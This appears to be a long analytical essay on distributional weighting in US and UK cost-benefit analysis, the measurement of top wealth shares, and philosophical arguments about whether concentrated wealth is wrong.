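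Critics also argued that the weights contradicted the government's tax policy. President Biden had promised not to raise taxes on households with incomes below $400,000. But under the formula, an extra dollar for a household just below that limit counts only a tenth as much as one for a median-income household, which seems to imply that the government should tax households near the limit much more.

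A partial answer is that taxes change how much people work and how hard they try to avoid paying, while the weights describe only what a dollar is worth to whoever has it. A campaign promise also isn't a theory of wellbeing. Even so, the weights are steep. They imply that taking a dollar from a household with $400,000 is worthwhile if just 10 cents reaches a household with $75,000. With the average ε that Capozza and Srinivasan found among Americans, 57 cents would have to reach the poorer household.

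### A weight of one

In August 2023, while OMB was still revising its draft, thirteen former presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis and two former editors of its journal wrote to the official in charge. In their letter, reproduced in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Letter to OIRA Administrator on Circular A4* (2023), they supported more reporting of who gains and who loses but opposed the weights. They said economists had no widely accepted principles for comparing one person's utility with another's. They also doubted that agencies could do the weighting, since few analyses had estimated how both costs and benefits were spread across incomes.

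A strong practical objection to weights is that an agency may not know who ultimately bears a rule's costs. Cordes gives the example of a rule that makes producers cut carbon emissions. The producers pay at first, but they may pass the cost on to workers through lower wages or to customers through higher prices. An agency can't choose the right weight without knowing which of these happens. Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, adds that agencies often ignored the older guidance on distribution, and that many analyses of major rules lacked a complete estimate even of total benefits. By contrast, Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* argues that many federal agencies could use weights, and that doing so would overcome a bias against people with low incomes.

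The objection that weights require comparing people is weaker, because the ordinary method compares them too. OMB wrote that "any approach to estimating aggregate net benefits uses distributional weights", and that the traditional approach sets them so that a dollar has equal value for everyone. A weight of 1 is as much a moral choice as a weight of 0.25, though people notice it less. The traditional approach therefore relies on the kind of comparison it was supposed to avoid, as the compensation test does.

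Cordes accepts that the ordinary method contains this assumption, but thinks analysts should keep efficiency and fairness apart by presenting the ordinary total, showing separately who gains and who loses, and leaving the weighing to politicians. One advantage is that readers would see that the Riverside barrier costs twice what its users would pay, which a weighted total of $1.3 million doesn't show on its own. But the ordinary total comes first, so it looks like the result, and the table of winners and losers looks like a comment on it. Publishing totals for several values of ε, including zero, would avoid presenting any one of them as the result.

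### Why deaths were different

OMB made an exception for deaths, which agencies value by how much money people accept for taking small risks. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year in return for $1,200 in higher pay. The extra risk will kill one of them on average, and together they will receive $12 million. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. In 2022 American agencies typically used between $10 million and $12 million. OMB stresses that the figure applies only to small risks spread over many people, and does not put a price on any particular person's life.

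Agencies have long placed the same value on preventing a death whatever the person's income, even though richer people will usually pay more to avoid the same risk. Strictly following willingness to pay would mean valuing a rule that prevents a death in richer Hillside more highly than one that prevents a death in poorer Riverside. Assuming that willingness to pay rises in proportion to income, Viscusi (2025), in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, calculates that the common value is 1.9 times what workers at the 10th percentile of income would pay, and 1.4 times what those at the 25th percentile would pay. Viscusi, who wanted OMB to drop the weights, concluded that the ordinary method already redistributes a good deal.

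If agencies had then applied the weights as well, preventing one death would have been worth about $56 million among households with $25,000 and about $320,000 among households with $1 million. In the final circular, OMB told agencies not to do this. It reasoned that willingness to pay for safety rises with income at the same rate as the marginal utility of income falls:

$12 million × (yᵢ / y_med)^1.4 × (yᵢ / y_med)^(−1.4) = $12 million

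The first power reflects richer people's greater willingness to pay, the second is the distributional weight, and the two cancel. On this reasoning, weighting each person's willingness to pay gives the same value for everyone.

The cancellation works only if both exponents are 1.4. Most American studies of wages and dangerous work find that willingness to pay for safety rises more slowly with income, with an exponent of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, and the Department of Transportation uses 1. With an exponent of 1, the weighted value of preventing a death would be $18.6 million at an income of $25,000 and $8.1 million at $200,000. The formula then implies that the poorer person's safety is worth more than twice as much, but OMB kept the same value for both.

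The equality probably came before the exponents. Most people think a government should try equally hard to prevent anyone's death, and would still think so if a new study of wages changed the exponent to 0.8. Their reason is that people are equal, which is not a fact about the value of an extra dollar. OMB relied on a similar judgement elsewhere in the circular. If a rule protects people whose disabilities shorten their lives, counting the years it saves would make it look less valuable. OMB told agencies to use the average life expectancy for people of that age instead, and gave fairness as one of its reasons.

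Using the same dollar value for every life can still work against the poorer people it is meant to protect. Suppose a safety rule would prevent one death a year among households with $50,000, and would cost those same households $10 million through higher bills. The ordinary analysis values the prevented death at $12 million, so the rule passes. But if OMB's exponent is right, these households would pay only $6.8 million for the extra safety, and would rather keep the rest for food or rent. Under the 2023 circular, the benefit stays at $12 million while the weighted cost rises to $17.6 million, so the rule fails. The weights therefore stop the government from making poorer people buy more safety than they want. This reason for rejecting the rule would not apply if richer taxpayers were paying.

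### The withdrawal

Agencies had to apply the new circular to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to most other final rules from 1 January 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), directing OMB to revoke the circular and restore the September 2003 version. OMB did so in a memorandum on 12 February, according to a White House list. In April, Vought's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) restored the 1992 text of the companion circular on federal spending.

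The former presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis had predicted this, warning that if the guidance seemed to favour one side's policies, a later government would replace it with guidance that favoured its own. But the new administration went well beyond restoring a weight of 1. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, explain that President Clinton's 1993 order, which requires a rule's benefits to justify its costs, formally remains in force. Agencies must now also repeal ten rules for each new one, and the savings from the repeals must exceed the new rule's costs. This test does not count any rule's benefits.

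In October 2025 an OMB memorandum shortened the review of deregulatory rules to 28 days, or 14 if an agency considers the old rule plainly unlawful. Stuart Shapiro, a former OMB analyst, writes in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) that agencies also no longer have to quantify certain benefits of deregulation, such as "increases in the scope of private freedom". Shapiro thinks a future president who favours regulation will have little reason to require detailed analysis either.

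The Environmental Protection Agency went further in January 2026, when it limited nitrogen oxide emissions from gas turbines without estimating the value of the health benefits. The agency said such estimates were too uncertain. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) describes this as the end of a longstanding practice. Fraas and colleagues object that the agency's analysis gives the costs to businesses in dollars but discusses illness and early death only in words. Uncertainty is a good reason to publish a range. Hardly anyone believes the health benefits are worth nothing, but leaving them out of the total has the same effect as valuing them at zero.

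Some critics on the other side also want less cost-benefit analysis, at least for some rules. The Hamilton Project's *Reforming regulation* announced a proposal by Greg Leiserson of New York University's Tax Law Center to stop requiring it for rules on taxes, Social Security and other transfers. The ordinary method is particularly unhelpful for these rules. If a rule moves $100 from taxpayers to a pensioner, the gain and the loss cancel, and the total is zero before any effects on behaviour. The case for such a rule depends on whether the pensioner needs the money more, and the total can reflect that only if it includes a distributional weight.

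### Britain's two elasticities

The British Treasury has allowed distributional weights for much longer, and with less controversy. A new edition of the Green Book, its guidance on appraising public spending, came out in February 2026. The 2022 edition used the same kind of formula as OMB, with an exponent of 1.3. At a third of the median income, this gives a weight of 4.2, compared with OMB's 4.7, so the Riverside barrier would have passed under this formula as well.

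British officials can also count benefits in WELLBYs, which the Treasury's 2021 guidance valued at £13,000 each in 2019 prices. Like the American value of a statistical life, this value is the same for everyone. A richer person would probably pay more for an extra point of satisfaction, but the official value does not rise with income, so applying an income weight as well would adjust for income twice.

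The Green Book used a lower elasticity for comparing people at different times. Governments discount future benefits partly because they expect people to be richer later, so that an extra pound will do less for them. Cordes sets out the British calculation:

discount rate = 1.5% + 1.0 × 2% = 3.5%

The 1.5% is for the passage of time itself, the 2% is expected growth, and the 1.0 is the elasticity of marginal utility. If the elasticity were 1.3, the value the Treasury used for distributional weights, the discount rate would be 4.1% instead of 3.5%. A benefit of £100 in thirty years is worth about £36 today at 3.5% and £30 at 4.1%.

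So raising the elasticity to help the poor today also gives less weight to people in the future, provided they will be richer. One could avoid this by including a moral concern for the worse off only in the weights between people living now, but the same concern should apply between generations, where the worse off are usually the people alive today. The Treasury's 2026 review of the discount rate therefore concerns fairness as well as growth. If incomes stopped growing, the second term would disappear, and £100 in thirty years would be worth £64 today whichever elasticity the Treasury chose.

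## What people object to when they object to concentrated wealth

Distributional weights can make a rich household's gain count for very little, but they never make it a loss. Under the American formula of 2023, an extra $100 for a household with an income of $1 million still adds about $2.70 to the total. Many people who object to great fortunes would not consider that gain an improvement, for quite different reasons. They may think that the money could do more good elsewhere, that other people have too little, that the rich buy political power, that they dominate or look down on everyone else, that they got rich unfairly, or that nobody needs so much. None of these reasons depends on living with inequality making people feel worse, and the evidence that it does is weak.

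In public debate, people making any of these complaints tend to cite the same statistic, the share of a country's wealth owned by the richest 1%.

### How anyone knows what the richest own

In the United States, the top 1% held a record 32.5% of household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, up from 31.1% a year earlier (FRED, *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*). The bottom half of households held 2.3%, according to Federal Reserve figures reported in Beren (2026), *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*. The richest 0.1% held 15%, or about $204 million per household. Osmonbekov (2026), in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, links their recent gains to the stock market, since shares and mutual funds make up more than half of what they own. World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* estimates that the richest tenth of people worldwide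 hold three-quarters of wealth and the poorest half hold 2%.

These are estimates, because the United States has no register of who owns what. The Federal Reserve starts from a survey it conducts every three years. Interviewers sometimes spend hours going through a household's financial records, and they visit additional wealthy households identified through tax data. Statisticians use national totals to fill in the quarters between surveys. As Equitable Growth's *Defining top wealth and income thresholds for U.S. tax policy design* (2026) explains, the survey does not reach the very richest, so researchers often add the 400 people on *Forbes* magazine's list.

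Another method estimates wealth from the income reported on tax returns. If someone reports $200 of interest and bonds pay 5%, their bonds must be worth $200 / 0.05 = $4,000. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of return. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, who built the best-known series, at first assumed that rich and poor people earn similar returns on the same kind of asset. In *Top Wealth in America*, Smith, Zidar and Zwick linked 3.2 billion records of interest payments to the people who received them. They found that in 2016 the richest 0.01% earned 3.8% on interest-paying assets, while the bottom 99.9% earned about 1%. Someone who receives $3.8 million of interest at 3.8% has $100 million in bonds and loans, but assuming a 1% return would put the figure at $380 million.

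Saez and Zucman then revised their method, and for 2016 the two teams' estimates are now fairly close.

| Share of US wealth, 2016 | Smith and colleagues | Saez and Zucman, revised |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 33.7% | 36.3% |
| Richest 0.1% | 15.7% | 18.4% |
| Richest 0.01% | 7.1% | 9.3% |

The two teams' estimates of the top 1%'s share of wealth differ by 2.6 percentage points, and 2.2 of those points concern the richest 0.01%, some 24,000 people. Tax returns reveal least about these people, because a founder who never sells a share in a company that pays no dividends may own billions in stock and report almost no income from it. Saez and Zucman (2022), in *Top Wealth in America: A Reexamination*, compared the other team's estimates with shareholders' filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission and concluded that the estimates understate billionaires' company shares by a factor of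 2.1. The other team replied in a *Report on "Top Wealth in America: A Reexamination"* (2022) that they had already considered each criticism, and that Saez and Zucman should do more to show how much each one changes the overall picture.

Rich lists have their own problems. In *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?*, Balkir, Saez and colleagues (2025) use the *Forbes* list to calculate that roughly the 400 richest Americans owned 0.9% of household wealth in 1982 and 4.1% in 2025. But when people on the list die and leave a taxable estate, the estate's reported value averages only about 30% of the *Forbes* figure. Journalists may overvalue private companies or miss debts, and heirs have a good reason to report low values, so the true value could be far from either figure.

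The top share also depends on how wealth is defined. In *Measuring top wealth shares in the UK*, Advani, Summers and Tarrant (2025) estimate that the top 1% in Britain held between 14.4% and 16.5% of wealth in 2016 to 2018, depending on the definition, and switching definitions replaces 40% of the people in that group. In the United States, most series leave out Social Security, the state pension that many poorer households rely on in old age. Smith and colleagues find that counting it, together with some other pension promises, would flatten the upward trend. Still, their main series shows the top 1% share rising by 6.6 percentage points between 1989 and 2016, and Saez and Zucman's revised series shows a rise of 7.7. Few people who object to a top share of 36% would stop objecting at 34%, so resolving the dispute over measurement would do very little to settle whether concentrated wealth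 is wrong.

### What the money could do, and what others lack

A utilitarian objects to a fortune because the same money would usually do more good in poorer people's hands. To measure this objection, we would need to know how much good a unit of money does now and how much it would do elsewhere, after any losses in the transfer.

It is harder to work out what the world would gain from redirecting wealth than from redirecting income. Most of a billionaire's fortune is ownership of companies, whose factories and software are already in use. If she sells shares to buy malaria nets, somebody else now owns part of the factory, and the workers and cloth that go into the nets can't make something else. The world might give up a yacht or research on a new drug. The objection is therefore clearest when it is about what rich people consume. It also applies to ordinary people in rich countries, who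 Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) should give up far more than they do, for much the same reason that a billionaire should. Someone who objects to billionaires but not to a surgeon's second car must have another reason in mind.

In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), Harry Frankfurt argued that people who complain about inequality are usually upset that some have too little, and mistake this for being upset that some have less than others. He pointed out that the gap between the comfortable and the very rich rarely troubles us, though it can be enormous. On his view, what matters morally is that everyone has enough. If ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive and there are only forty units, dividing them equally gives everyone four units and all ten die, while giving five units each to eight people saves eight lives.

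Frankfurt also thought that comparing ourselves with others distracts us from working out what we need for our own lives. For him, the relevant data would be how many people have less than enough, and how far short they fall. If everyone had enough, he would not object to a fortune, however large.

Critics mostly accept that it is important for people to have enough, but think other aspects of distribution matter too. Paula Casal makes this distinction in *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007). Suppose a city where nobody is in need receives a windfall and gives all of it to the residents of its richest street. Residents of the other streets seem to have a complaint, even though they already have enough.

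### Whether wealth buys political power

John Rawls's complaint about great wealth would remain even if everyone were comfortable. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he required that the political liberties have their "fair value". Everyone should be free to vote, speak and run for office, and people who are similarly able and motivated should also have roughly the same chance of influencing policy, whatever their class. Rawls required this only of the political liberties because public debate has limited space. If my neighbour buys up the advertising before an election, fewer people will hear me, but if he builds a magnificent chapel, I can still pray as I did before.

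Rawls's remedies included public funding of campaigns, limits on donations and, in later work, spreading the ownership of property widely. If rules on donations worked perfectly, the objection about political influence would not count against a fortune. We need to measure influence, meaning how much more likely a policy becomes when rich people support it than when other people support it equally strongly.

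Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure the political influence of affluent Americans in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed national policies from 1981 to 2002, estimated the views of people at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, and checked whether the government adopted each proposal within four years. They also recorded the positions of major interest groups. When they analyzed these views and positions together, those of the affluent and the interest groups predicted policy, while those of the average citizen had almost no effect. The government adopted about 18% of proposals that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45% of those that four in five supported.

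The study can't show that America is an oligarchy, though it quickly became famous as proof of that. Its affluent respondents had household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, so they were well off but far from billionaires. Their views also correlated strongly (0.78) with those of middle-income respondents, which makes it difficult to separate the two groups' effects. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that the study's statistical model badly underestimates the influence of middle-income people. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%.

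But counting wins also has weaknesses. It treats a 51% to 49% disagreement like an 80% to 20% one, and it credits a group with a win whenever the group opposed a change that didn't happen. In an earlier book, *Affluence and Influence* (2012), Gilens looked separately at proposals on which the groups were at least ten points apart. Policy on these proposals still followed the views of the affluent and had no clear relation to those of the middle. Studies of Germany by Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer found a similar bias towards better-off citizens, although private donations matter much less in German elections, so money is probably not the only cause. Politicians may share the views of the class they come from.

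Benjamin Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright interviewed 83 rich people in the Chicago area, whose average wealth was about $14 million. Only 35% of them thought the government should spend whatever is necessary to give all children good public schools, compared with 87% of the general public. The sample was small and came from one city, but the difference is large. If rich people do have extra influence, differences like this would change what governments do.

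The best evidence that donating brings an advantage comes from an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016). A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with its members, all of whom had given money to campaigns. It told about a third of the offices, chosen at random, that the members were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when they knew they would be meeting donors.

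Access is not the same as influence, though. In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed research on whether donations affect votes in Congress and found that about three in four estimates showed no significant effect. Giving has since become very concentrated. By one calculation, the 0.01% of American adults who gave most supplied over 40% of campaign money in 2012. The World Inequality Lab reports that the richest tenth provide most political donations in France and South Korea. This research as a whole makes it likely that better-off people have more influence than others, but it doesn't show how much their influence grows when the top 1%'s share of wealth rises from 30% to 33%.

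### Landlords, employers and standing

The tenant who has to flatter the landlord to keep a flat is in the kind of relationship that Elizabeth Anderson put at the centre of the subject in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999). She was criticising philosophers who thought justice should compensate people for bad luck. She suggested that a state following their view would insult people while equalising resources, because it would have to write to tell them they were getting a cheque for being untalented or ugly. Her alternative was relational equality, in which people relate to each other as equals and nobody has to grovel.

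T. M. Scanlon's *Why Does Inequality Matter?* (2018) separates several objections that Anderson's examples tend to combine. One is that wealth can give some people unacceptable control over others' lives. Another is that it can create humiliating differences in status, for example when a family can't take part in ordinary social life because it can't afford the necessary clothes or a phone. Either problem can occur without the other, since a respectful landlord may still be able to evict tenants at will, and a snob may have no power over anyone. We would therefore need to record both who can interfere with whom without answering for it and whether people can appear in public without shame.

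Anderson accepts large differences in income if everyone has what they need to function as an equal and money can't easily buy status or influence. A defender of wealth could therefore argue that if the trouble is insecure leases, the government should reform tenancy law and leave the landlord's fortune alone. This is often the better remedy, and it would also help tenants whose landlords own only one flat. It works less well if landlords are rich enough to stop the reform.

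### Nozick and the basketball player

Robert Nozick thought that all arguments from the shape of a distribution ignore the essential question of how people came to own what they have. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asks readers to pick whatever distribution they consider just. Suppose it gives everyone $100. Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star, then signs a contract that pays him 25 cents from every ticket. Over the season, a million people each happily pay to see him. Each fan now has $99.75 and Chamberlain has $250,100.

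Nozick asks what could be unjust about this. People were entitled to their $100, they chose to spend some of it on basketball, and anyone who stayed at home still has their full share. To preserve the original distribution, the government would have to keep stopping people from making such choices, or keep taking back what others freely gave. He compared taxing earnings to forced labour. Under his theory, a holding is just if the owner acquired it fairly from nature or received it in a voluntary transfer from someone entitled to it, and past violations should be corrected.

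Thomas Nagel replied in 1975 that Nozick assumes what he needs to prove. If the $100 came with the right to do anything with it, untaxed, Chamberlain may keep everything. But someone who favours equality might have handed out the $100 on the condition that people pay tax on what they earn, in which case the fans can't transfer to Chamberlain a freedom from tax that they never had.

G. A. Cohen pointed out that a fan who gladly pays 25 cents for a game may not have considered what Chamberlain could do with the money. If many such payments create a class of people with power over everybody else, the fans may regret it. People who stayed at home and children not yet born may regret it too, and they never agreed to the payments. Rawls similarly argued that even when each bargain is fair, the combined results over decades can leave some people too poor to bargain freely, so the tax system has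 to keep restoring fair conditions. These replies seem to me sound against the claim that people have an absolute right to untaxed wealth.

They do not show that Chamberlain did anything wrong, and Nozick's example still counts against calling a fortune unjust because of its size alone.

A fortune can also be unjust under Nozick's theory. If somebody's grandfather seized the land that made the family rich, the family has no just claim to it. Nozick admitted that past injustice might be so great that correcting it would require a more extensive state for a while. In *The Examined Life* (1989), he proposed letting people bequeath what they had earned but not what they had inherited. Judging a fortune this way requires knowing its history, including any theft, monopoly, political favour or inheritance behind it. Federal Reserve data don't record that history. They also don't follow the same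 households over time, as the economist Eric Zwick told Osmonbekov, so they can't show whether the households in the top 0.1% today are the same ones as in the past.

When a fortune comes from a new product, economists can add that other people usually gained far more than the innovator did. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators captured only about 2% of the social value of their innovations. This is a good answer to the claim that every billionaire got rich at others' expense, but the estimate is an average and is little help in judging a fortune built on land or a government licence.

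### More than anyone needs

Ingrid Robeyns, a philosopher at Utrecht University, holds that nobody should have more than a certain amount of wealth, a view she calls limitarianism. In *Limitarianism* (2024), she suggests a political limit of roughly 10 million euros, pounds or dollars per person for a country with good public services, and an ethical limit of about 1 million that people should set for themselves. The exact figures depend on the country. She argues that money above some level does not help its owner live better, threatens democracy, and could instead meet other people's urgent needs.

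The quantity to measure is therefore the wealth above the limit. A couple could keep 20 million under Robeyns's political limit, and the average household in the American top 0.1% has about ten times that. The group's 136,779 households have nearly $28 trillion in total, so if each is a couple, about $25 trillion is over the limit. The government could not raise nearly that much by making these households sell their assets, because share prices would collapse if all the largest owners had to sell at once.

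Critics ask why there should be a limit at all. If the reason is unmet need, the government should choose the taxes that raise the most for people in need, and a 100% rate above 10 million might raise less than a lower one, since hardly anyone would try to earn more. If the reason is democracy, a fortune of 11 million seems harmless in a country with strict rules on donations. Robeyns can reply that a limit would reduce the power of the very rich even if it raised no money. That is plausible, but the case for a limit then rests mainly on Rawls's objection, and the level of the limit should depend on how easily people can turn money into power.

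### Two countries with the same top share

Consider two imaginary countries, Alder and Birch. The richest 1% own a third of the wealth in both.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth share of the richest 1% | 33% | 33% |
| Average wealth of the richest 1% | 1 million | 20 million |
| Average wealth of everyone else | 20,200 | 404,000 |
| People without enough food or medicine | 40% | None |
| Origin of the largest fortunes | Land their families seized | Software people chose to buy |
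| Who pays for election campaigns | The state, equally per voter | Mostly the richest 1% |
| Tenants whom landlords can evict at will | None | Half |

Frankfurt would object to Alder, where many people lack necessities, but not to Birch. A utilitarian would also worry more about Alder, since money could do much more good there. Nozick would want Alder's landowners to give back what their families took. Rawls and Anderson would object to Birch because of its campaigns and its leases. Robeyns would also object to Birch, since its richest people have twice her wealth limit, while the rich in Alder are far below it.

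The top 1% share is the same in both countries, so we can't use it to determine which of these complaints applies. Changing the share may not resolve them either. If Birch taxed its richest citizens until they owned a fifth of the wealth, they could still pay for every campaign and evict anyone they wanted. The share is a useful warning that something may be wrong, particularly where money easily buys influence, but we need the other rows of the table to find out what is wrong.

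### A pope's judgement, without a number

People often hold several of these objections at once. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching) about artificial intelligence, Leo XIV (2026) writes that the world's wealth has grown but is "increasingly concentrated in fewer hands". He observes that some regions spend heavily on unnecessary treatments while others lack equipment that could save millions of lives. He wants tax systems to take less from poor people and "ask for more from those with greater resources". He also says that taxation, social protection and industrial policy must together correct the imbalances that come from concentrated wealth and power.

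Leo's reasons begin with ownership. In Catholic teaching, God meant the earth's goods for everyone, so private property is legitimate but subordinate to that purpose. Leo quotes his predecessor Francis, for whom solidarity includes restoring "to the poor what belongs to them". On this view, taxing the rich is closer to returning property than to charity. Nozick would reject this completely, although he too thinks the justice of a fortune depends on who has a rightful claim to it.

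Leo counts algorithms, data, patents and digital platforms among the goods meant for all, and thinks that leaving them in a few hands shuts others out. He also expects automation to threaten jobs, and writes that in the age of AI and robotics politics can no longer rely only on the market's "invisible hand". He thinks redistribution after the fact would not be enough, because work is where people contribute and form relationships, and insecure jobs make it hard for the young to find their way and for families to stay together. In his view, the state therefore has a duty to promote employment. Leo would still object to a country that taxed AI companies heavily and paid everyone a comfortable income but left most people with nothing to do, and figures for income or wealth would not show why.

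Leo also asks for new measures to complement GDP, but his passages on taxation contain no rate and no limit on wealth. He bases them on the dignity of each person, which he calls immeasurable. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* criticises the lack of specifics, and a finance minister might too. American proposals range from 2% a year on household wealth above $50 million to 10% above $250 million, and the encyclical gives no basis for choosing between them. But a moral judgement can be right without being that precise. For example, someone can know that a landlord's power over a tenant is wrong without knowing the best rate of property tax.

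In *Markets, AI, and Human Flourishing*, a reply from the market-oriented Mercatus Center, Abbott (2026) shares many of Leo's aims but thinks he confuses moral ends with economic means. Higher taxes on the rich can discourage investment and risky new ventures, and workers may then bear part of the cost through slower productivity growth. Poor people gain a lot when technology makes things cheaper, and AI could give them tutoring, translation or legal information that only the rich can afford now. Heavy regulation might protect the largest AI companies, since they can pay for lawyers and compliance staff that new competitors can't afford.

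The weight this deserves depends partly on facts that economists have not settled. Equitable Growth reports that research teams estimating the revenue from a wealth tax assume avoidance and evasion of anywhere from 10% to nearly 50%. If the higher figure is right, the tax would do much less for people who have too little. Abbott's points matter less to someone who objects to domination or unfair acquisition, because a fortune can be productive even if it was built on stolen land.

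Abbott also warns that governments fail, because organised interests capture regulators and win loopholes that ordinary citizens don't get. This is a good reason to doubt that a new tax or agency will work as intended. But it also supports Rawls's worry, since rich people are among those best able to buy such favours. Taxes that would reduce their influence may be hardest to pass in countries where they already have a great deal of it.

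## Whether these objections can enter an economist's objective

Suppose 100 people own 50 each. Then one of them, Dan, comes to own 5,000, while everyone else still has 50. The richest 1%'s share of wealth rises from 1% to just over 50%, and many people would think something has gone wrong. But if each person's wellbeing depends only on what they own themselves, Dan is better off and nobody is worse off, so the change is an improvement by the Pareto principle. Raising inequality aversion makes the improvement smaller but doesn't turn it into a loss.

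| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean wealth | 50 | 99.5 |
| Equally distributed equivalent, ε = 1 | 50 | 52.4 |
| Equally distributed equivalent, ε = 2 | 50 | 50.5 |
| Mean × (1 − Gini) | 50 | 50.5 |
| Wealth of the worst off | 50 | 50 |

The last measure doesn't rise, because it depends only on the worst-off member of society. It therefore violates the Pareto principle as usually stated, but satisfies a weaker version, which says that a change is an improvement if everyone gains. Even someone who accepts only the weaker version can't say that Dan's gain makes society worse, unless tiny changes in wealth can abruptly change her ranking. If the gain did make society worse, we could also give all 100 people a small sum. If the sum were small enough, society would still be worse than at the start even though everyone was richer, which contradicts the weaker version.

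To condemn Dan's gain, a function needs a large enough penalty for the gap itself. One example is

score = mean − k × (mean × Gini)

where k sets the size of the penalty. At k = 1 this is the fourth measure in the table. At k = 1.1 the score falls from 50 to 45.6, so the change counts as a loss. But then a fire that destroyed 4,950 of Dan's wealth would count as an improvement, even though it helped nobody.

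### Levelling down

Parfit made this implication famous in a 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?*. If inequality is bad in itself, he argued, then a disaster that makes the better off as badly off as everyone else must be in one way an improvement. It would also be in one way better to blind everyone who can see in a world where some people are blind. Many people find this absurd, and Parfit called it the levelling-down objection. Prioritarians escape it because they give Dan's gains little weight but never count them as losses.

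Most egalitarians reply that equality is only one of the things they value. With k = 0.5, the fire reduces inequality but lowers the total score from 75 to 50, so it is better in one respect and much worse overall. The philosopher Larry Temkin also questioned the assumption that a change can be better in some respect only if it is better for someone. He imagined an afterlife in which sinners fare better than saints. Many of us think there is something bad about this, even if making the sinners worse off would do nothing for the saints. Temkin's example gives us good reason to doubt that the objection refutes egalitarianism. But it doesn't help someone who wants to condemn Dan's fortune overall, because she needs a k above 1 to do so, and then she has to welcome the fire as well.

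Other egalitarians value equality only when it benefits somebody, which avoids the objection but leaves them with no complaint about Dan. Still others object to injustice in how inequality comes about. Parfit accepted that his argument does not apply to them, since they can condemn Dan for stealing his 4,950 without believing that a fire would improve anything. But their complaint is about what Dan did, which is not an input to a function of people's wealth.

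### Fairness against unanimity

An economist might try to add such facts to the function, with a bonus for secure leases or a deduction for stolen land. *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2001) proves that doing this violates even the weaker version of the principle.

Suppose a country can choose between two housing systems. Under the first, every tenant has a secure lease. Under the second, landlords can evict tenants at will, but rents are just low enough that every tenant and every landlord is exactly as well off as under the first. Someone who thinks nobody should live at another's mercy still prefers the secure system, and her function scores it 110 and the insecure one 100. Now give everyone in the insecure system a little more money. If her function is continuous, meaning that small changes in money make only small changes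 in the score, a small enough gift will raise the score only slightly, say to 101. Everyone is now better off under the insecure system, but she still ranks the secure one higher.

The same proof works for any function that ranks two states differently when each person is equally well off in both. Kaplow and Shavell have in mind ideas such as rewarding merit, making the punishment fit the crime, or judging people's lives by their capabilities instead of their utilities.

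One could reject the assumption of continuity and, for example, let fairness matter only as a tie-breaker between states that leave each person equally well off. The function would then never go against a unanimous preference, but an extra penny for each person would outweigh any amount of insecurity. Or one could add security to the list of things that make a life go well, so that tenants without it are worse off whatever they think. The function would then obey a Pareto principle for wellbeing as the list defines it, but it could still favour a system that nobody wants.

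Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang replied in 2003 that the theorem proves less than it seems to. To social choice theorists, "welfarism" requires both that only wellbeing matters within a society and that the same function applies whatever people's tastes are. The theorem supports the second requirement only if we also assume that society's ranking is transitive (if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z) and that its ranking of two options does not depend on people's views about other options.

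If we drop the second assumption, we can use fairness to help decide how to compare people, as equivalent income does. It respects Ben's own preferences about his bad back, but how much priority he gets depends on what he would pay for perfect health, even when no available policy would cure him. This dependence seems acceptable, because his answer is good evidence of how much the pain matters to him. Giving up transitivity would be much worse, since a government could approve a series of changes, each judged an improvement, and end up where it started.

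Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in a reply also titled *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, agreed with the point but thought it irrelevant to their own, because people who want the punishment to fit the crime want this in their own society, not just a different function for societies with different tastes. Kaplow and Shavell seem right about the housing example. A fairer way of comparing tenants with landlords could give tenants more weight, but it can't make the secure system better when every tenant and every landlord is equally well off under both systems.

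Sen had found a related conflict in 1970, now known as the liberal paradox. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let his lewd neighbour read it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man may decide what he reads, nobody reading the book ranks above the prude reading it, and the neighbour reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both men would rather the prude read it than the neighbour, so the ranking is circular.

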